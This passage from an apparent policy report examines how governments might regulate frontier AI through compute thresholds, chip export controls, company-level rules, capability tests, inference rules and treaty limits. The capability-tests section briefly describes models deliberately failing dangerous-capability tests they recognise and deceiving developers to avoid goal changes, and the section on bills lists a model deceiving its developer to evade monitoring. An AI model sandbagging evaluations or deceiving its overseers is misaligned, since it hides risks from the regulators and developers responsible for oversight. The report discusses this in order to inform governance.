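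They also object that the sum leaves out distillation, reward models and some of the computation behind synthetic data. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Reward models can matter as much, yet the European count excludes the compute used to train them. OpenAI's researchers credited reward models, along with a "universal verifier", for the company's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Moonshot used models to generate whole practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes, and the rules on synthetic data do not neatly fit that kind of work.

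The European guidelines, published in July 2025, address part of this objection by counting the compute used to generate private synthetic data and discarded samples, but they do not address the part about teacher models and reward models.

Finally, a model's abilities in use depend on more than its training. The post's example is Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's models access to files and other tools without changing their weights. Using more computation to answer a question has a similar effect.

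According to the post, adjusting the threshold every so often probably won't be enough, because developers keep adding new kinds of training whose effects nobody has measured well. Such adjustments would let regulators keep up if the only change were that pretraining was becoming more efficient.

Heim and Koessler still have the best reply to these objections, which is that a first filter does not have to measure capability. Compute works as one because a developer plans it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

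This defence of thresholds is convincing, but it depends on what happens when the filter misclassifies a model. The AI Act provides for both models wrongly caught and models missed. A developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but must supply the evidence and comply with the duties while the Commission decides. Safety measures are not grounds for an exemption, because the Commission considers that the risk remains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It could have used this power for a model like Kimi K2.5.

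The state laws have no equivalent for a single model. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. New York will include proposed updates in yearly reports from 2028, and Illinois will do so from 2029.

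Outside checks are currently the weakest part of the system. Ansari notes that neither the EU nor the United States, under its former federal rules, had an independent technical way to verify the compute that developers report. The highest estimate of GPT-4.5's compute is about nine times the lowest, which shows how little outsiders can establish without the developer's help.

### How many models will cross the lines

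A compute threshold also fails if it catches more models than a regulator can examine. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028.

| Threshold in FLOP | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

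They first projected the total compute used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40 per cent would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after that. Then they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following a pattern in data from 2017 to 2023. The share of a year's training compute that goes to models of size m or smaller is roughly

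F(m) = (m / M)ᵏ

where M is the size of the largest model and k is close to 1. With k equal to 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest take 90 per cent of the compute.

The same pattern gives a quick estimate of the number of models. If the largest run takes a share s of the year's training compute, the number of new models above a threshold m₀ is about

(1 / s) × ln(M / m₀)

This example sets s at 16 per cent, near the middle of Kumar and Manning's assumptions on a logarithmic scale. If the largest model of the year takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train, about 29 new models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. If the largest takes four times as much the next year, the number rises to about 37. A fixed threshold therefore catches more new models each year as long as training runs keep growing.

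If the threshold is instead set at a tenth of the largest run, M/m₀ is always 10, and the formula gives about 14 models every year, however large the runs become. Kumar and Manning's full simulation gives a median of 14 to 16. That is a manageable number, but California also asks whether developers can know in advance whether a rule will cover them. They would struggle to know under this one, because they would have to guess the size of their rivals' largest run before starting their own.

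The forecasts do not directly give the number of regulated models. Some of the forecast models will never reach the European or American market. Companies that modify other developers' models could add to the total. The underlying database includes only notable models, so it misses some models well below the frontier.

If the number of models grew steadily from the April 2025 counts to the median forecasts, there would be about 60 above 10²⁵ and 10 above 10²⁶ by December 2026. It is hard to check how close the actual numbers are, because developers rarely publish their compute. Kumar and Manning's pattern also comes from years before reasoning training became common. If other developers follow OpenAI in replacing some pretraining with RL, fewer models than forecast may reach 10²⁶, even as models become more capable. New York's law requires its regulator to publish a list of the large frontier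 developers that have filed disclosure statements, so from 2027 there should at least be an official count of companies.

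## Policy studies: rules that look at chips, companies, capabilities or use

Besides setting training-compute thresholds, governments can control the sale of chips, regulate large developers as companies, test what models can do, or monitor how people use them. Some of these rules cover much of what the thresholds miss, but private practice tasks are hard to regulate with any of them.

### Controls on chips

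According to Ansari's survey of hardware controls, compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms because large clusters draw enough power to be noticeable, sellers can refuse to supply advanced chips, and operations can be counted. The United States has restricted supply since October 2022, when it began limiting exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it added further restrictions a year later. The controls define restricted chips by their performance and also cover chipmaking equipment. A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI OVERWATCH Act*, would require licences to export, re-export or transfer certain chips.

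A shortage of chips affects every stage of a developer's work. Suppose a company runs 100,000 H100s for a year at 40 per cent of full speed. It gets

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

If a tenth of this goes to the final training run, a training-compute threshold covers only 1.3 × 10²⁶. A chip control that halves the company's supply halves the whole amount. The company then has to cut pretraining, RL, experiments or the number of customers it serves, though it can choose which.

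China does seem to have far fewer chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses an Epoch AI count that attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, or less than 6 per cent. The count is much less informative about smuggling, because hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, so the illegal trade could be large or small. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of chips to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang denied having known about it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

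Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Ansari points out that export controls assume officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, and can stop restricted companies from renting chips or combining weaker ones. The controls provide no means of doing either. Cloud companies could help, because they know who is paying and for how many chip-hours. Software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when customers split a job between providers.

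Downloadable models also weaken chip controls because companies can train them further with few chips. For a model the size of Kimi K2, one pass through 10,000 practice tasks takes about 8.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Pretraining Kimi K2.5 took about 700 times as much compute. A hundred H100s could complete the pass in nine or ten days, even at 10 per cent of full speed, and export controls are unlikely to keep a hundred chips from a determined company. The controls are better at slowing the production of new base models than at preventing further training of existing ones. They also limit how many customers a developer can serve. But Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier while the controls were in force, so the controls have at most slowed them.

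Tracking chips also used to give governments advance warning. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could track the resources needed for pretraining to see which companies were scaling it up, and could roughly predict what the resulting models could do. Such predictions are harder for RL, because the results depend on the tasks and graders as well as the compute.

### Rules for companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating frontier AI companies instead of individual models. Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

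Under this trigger, a dollar spent on practice tasks counts the same as a dollar spent on chips. Anthropic reportedly considered spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, which could have brought it under the law without counting any compute. OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was also far above the threshold. MiniMax and Z.ai spent much less and would probably have been well below it.

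It is harder to tell whether Cursor would have crossed the threshold, because that depends on how much it also spent on experiments and staff. If chips cost $2 an hour and ran at 10 per cent of full speed, Cursor's own part of Composer 2.5's training would have cost between about $70 million and $190 million.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, where a failure in a firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug seldom changes like this after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. Several of the AI risks they describe come from a company's conduct rather than from any single model. For example, a foreign government might steal a valuable training method that a developer guarded badly. Or the developer might have one model that is a skilled agent but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has it. The two could be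 dangerous together even if neither is very dangerous alone.

Under rules for companies, a regulator also doesn't have to decide when a modified model counts as new. It could require regular reports on any major new capability in the models a company is training, storing or using, whether or not the company has released them. The reports could also cover the private tasks and experiments behind those capabilities, although Ball and Ramakrishnan don't specify what duties companies would have.

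Part of their case against compute thresholds depends on a narrow definition of "training compute" that includes only the compute used before RL and other post-training. The enacted laws count post-training too. But their example of OpenAI's o1-mini is still a problem for those laws, because this small model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

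A developer might try to escape the rule by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. Their answer is weaker on the objection that dangerous models may come from companies below the spending line. If dangerous abilities spread widely, they write, rules for the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they admit that they have no very good solution for the rest. Open-weight models from companies like MiniMax and Z.ai make this a practical concern.

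The US executive branch is considering a related idea, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Lawfare describes the main criticisms, that the industry would capture such a body or that it would produce stifling regulation, and argues that careful design can limit both risks. The organisation's staff might understand practice environments better than legislators do, but its members would include the companies that profit from keeping those environments private.

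### Tests of what a model can do

A capability test has an advantage over counting compute because it doesn't depend on how the model acquired the ability. If a model can break into a company network, the regulator doesn't need to know whether it learned this from pretraining, private tasks or another developer's outputs.

But a model can't be tested until it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the most worrying properties would probably arise during training, when they are hardest to measure. Testing intermediate versions would help, though a developer would have to stop to do it. A rule that applied only to models with known dangerous abilities would also give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. This is a reason to choose which models to test by some other measure, such as compute or company spending, and to use the test results to decide what happens next.

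A thorough test can also be expensive. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much inference compute as o1-mini. If a test has 100 tasks and a brief attempt at each costs $1, the test costs $100. With 10,000 times as much compute per task, it costs $1 million. A cheaper test might miss what a well-funded user could do with the same model. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act therefore requires developers to take inference compute into account.

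The score may also be misleading if the model can recognise a test. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite early experiments in which models seemed to deceive their developers to avoid changes to their goals, though how well these predict ordinary behaviour is disputed. Suppose a model can do 60 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks, but recognises half of those as tests and fails them on purpose. It scores 30 per cent, so a rule that applies at 50 per cent does not cover it. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence of danger than a low score is of safety.

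The US government already makes decisions about individual models. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, sees this as formalising government approval for releasing frontier models. The Commerce Department also restricted Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, members of both parties asked the department for its legal authority, its technical evaluations and its criteria for restoring access. Developers can't plan for criteria they don't know, and outsiders can't judge whether the government is testing for the right things.

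### Three bills in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in when the duties they impose begin and who does the testing.

The FRONTIER Act starts with a compute threshold. The July version, as summarised by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), covered models above 10²⁶ operations and counted later substantial modifications. Developers would have to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time they deployed it. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from internal use, and very large ones would have duties involving government-licensed independent verification organisations. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

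The text of the July bill from Rep. Trahan's office also lists critical safety incidents, such as theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. These incidents are evidence of what a model does, but the definitions apply only to frontier models. If a capable model falls below the compute threshold, as GPT-5 may have done, the same behaviour would not count as a critical safety incident. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

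Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so its main duty is tied to release. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent organisations for verification. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect put the administration's current practice into law.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. CAISI, the government's testing centre, could also limit how quickly capabilities grow, limit "inputs to the development of frontier models", and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers are enough to ban fully automated AI research.

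The wording about inputs is unusually relevant to premise 2 because RL compute and practice environments are both inputs, so CAISI might be able to restrict a developer's use of a particular kind of environment. Evaluators working inside the company would have some chance of seeing it. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, and a collection of tasks can go out of date sooner.

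### Rules for inference

Ord writes that developers might use more inference compute either when customers run the model or during training to produce a better model.

In the first scenario, a model below a training-compute threshold might perform like one well above it. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times as much inference compute. Research cited in the same report suggests that ten times as much inference is worth about 3 to 10 times as much pretraining. Four tenfold increases would then be worth 81 (3⁴) to 10,000 (10⁴) times as much pretraining, so Ord's factor of 1,000 is possible. But the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases, so not every model could make such a jump.

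In this scenario, if each answer takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. Someone who steals the weights still has to pay for that inference, so a thief who wants to flood the internet with AI agents gains much less. But someone who needs help with just one weapon could afford a lot of inference on that problem, and more models would be capable enough to help.

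Ord suggests that the law might cover any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, and any model with more than 10²⁴ that has also had post-training for long reasoning. The second threshold would have covered DeepSeek-R1, but also many less important models, since nearly every serious developer now trains for reasoning. Ord acknowledges that it would complicate the rules.

In the second scenario, a developer lets a model think for a long time, trains a new version to give equally good answers quickly, and repeats the process. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. A search program used a network's suggested moves to look many moves ahead, and the network then learned to predict the better moves that the search had found. The final system had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players.

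The method is less certain to work for general-purpose language models, because office work has no rules that determine success the way the rules of Go determine who won. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory had yet been seen to use it successfully for language models, and that it might stall quickly or work only in fields such as mathematics and coding.

The two scenarios need different rules. Inference during training counts towards the European threshold, but a developer could improve an unreleased model many times before the AI Act's duties applied. Ord thinks this may strengthen the case for regulating companies. Inference during deployment is easier to monitor, at least when the developer or a cloud company runs the model.

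In the 2026 study of inference rules, Ansari examines twenty mechanisms for monitoring use, verifying which model is running and stopping misuse. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but they are ready only where a cooperative company runs the model and users have low to medium skill. None of the twenty is adequate against a government that runs the model itself. Further training can also remove safeguards built into a model's weights, and monitoring every request raises privacy problems that monitoring a training run doesn't.

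Rules for inference might nevertheless slow the spread of private advantages. A legal duty to identify heavy users could make distillation more expensive, though services that resell access would still be a problem. The rule would then protect the top developers' lead in capability as well as the public, so its industry supporters would have a commercial interest in it.

### Limits in treaty proposals

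Some proposed international agreements would prohibit large training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits in drafts by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. A limit of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second is roughly the combined computing speed of 100 H100 chips.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Separate rule for post-training | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on hardware |
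|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban above 10²³ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring from 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licence for changes that increase capability | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, licence above 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | None | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, licence above 10¹⁸ |

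The compute limits in the strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of 1,000. Kimi K2, trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be illegal under Scher and colleagues' limit but would not need a licence under the proposals by Miotti and colleagues or Aguirre.

Scher and colleagues propose a separate limit on post-training, which addresses followers who start from existing models. It would stop Cursor, whose own training of Composer 2.5 used more than 100 times the permitted compute. It might also stop Thomson Reuters, whose budget would buy about twice the permitted amount. Yet the RL that turned DeepSeek's V3-Base into the much stronger R1-Zero probably used only about a sixth of the limit. The same proposal would have banned pretraining V3-Base, but strong base models already exist.

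A limit on post-training compute also makes good tasks more valuable. For a model the size of Kimi K2, 10²³ FLOP is enough for about 7.8 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each. A developer with better tasks and graders will improve its model more with that many attempts than a rival will. The treaty would restrict the amount of RL and leave private environments as one of the main ways to gain an advantage.

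Enforcement is difficult at this scale. Satellites can usually find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s because it needs about 10 megawatts of power and distinctive cooling equipment. In one test of satellite images, software found every site above 10 megawatts but missed the four smaller ones. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside. Even running at 10 per cent of full speed, they could reach the post-training limit in about four months.

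Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as limits get lower. Tracking new chips from the factory is more promising, because one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, three make the necessary memory, and one dominates advanced packaging. As a last resort, governments could halt production. This judgement covers only technical feasibility and leaves out the legal, commercial and political obstacles. Neither measure deals with chips that are already hidden when an agreement begins.

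Chips that counted their own operations would make such limits easier to check. Ansari cites an estimate that the technology would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would then take another four years for enough chips to have it.

### Rules for environments and data

Private tasks may matter a great deal, but a regulator would find them hard to control directly because they fall short on the three properties that make chips convenient to regulate.

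Practice tasks are mostly files, so storing them produces no heat or unusual power demand. Sellers can refuse to supply a particular collection, but a rival can build another from public code or have a rented model write one. Practice tasks also have no obvious unit to count, because how much a model learns from a task depends on the model, so a threshold based on the number of tasks would be a much worse guide to capability than one based on FLOP.

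Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a related problem with regulating dangerous training methods. A law that regulates a secret method by name has to describe it, and the description may help a foreign government copy it. A public list of environments that teach models to attack software would carry the same risk. A confidential register would be safer, but it would also attract thieves.

Narrower rules look more practical. Developers could keep records of the kinds of environment they use and show them to auditors or government evaluators. Regulators could ask for more detail about a few fields, such as hacking, where the purpose of a task is usually clear from its contents. They could also require suppliers to identify buyers of such environments. That would cover part of the trade, but not the tasks developers make themselves.

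These rules would depend on companies reporting honestly and on the regulator having jurisdiction. A regulator could use the rules to learn a good deal about what a cooperative American developer was training its models to do, but they would do little about an overseas developer that copied the files or built similar ones.

### What each kind of rule reaches

"Yes" in the table means the rule limits the activity or gives a regulator information about it. The entries describe what each kind of rule could reach if enforced. The entry for company-level rules applies only to companies above the spending line.

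| Instrument | Pretraining | RL compute | Environments and data | Experiments | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute thresholds | Yes | Yes | No, except compute for private synthetic data in Europe | No | No |
| Chip export controls | Yes | Mainly large programmes | No | Yes, at large scale | Mainly large services |
| Company-level rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, if regulators require records | Yes, if regulators require records | Internal use and the company's own services |
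| Capability tests | Only through the finished model | Only through the finished model | Only through the finished model | No, until they lead to a model | Yes, if testers allow enough of it |
| Inference rules | No | No | Only copying through a company's service | No | Yes for hosted models, no for downloaded ones |
| Treaty limits with tracked chips | Yes | Yes, with a separate limit in one proposal | No | Yes, on tracked chips | Yes, on tracked chips |
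| Direct rules for environments | No | No | Declared use and commercial sales | No | No |
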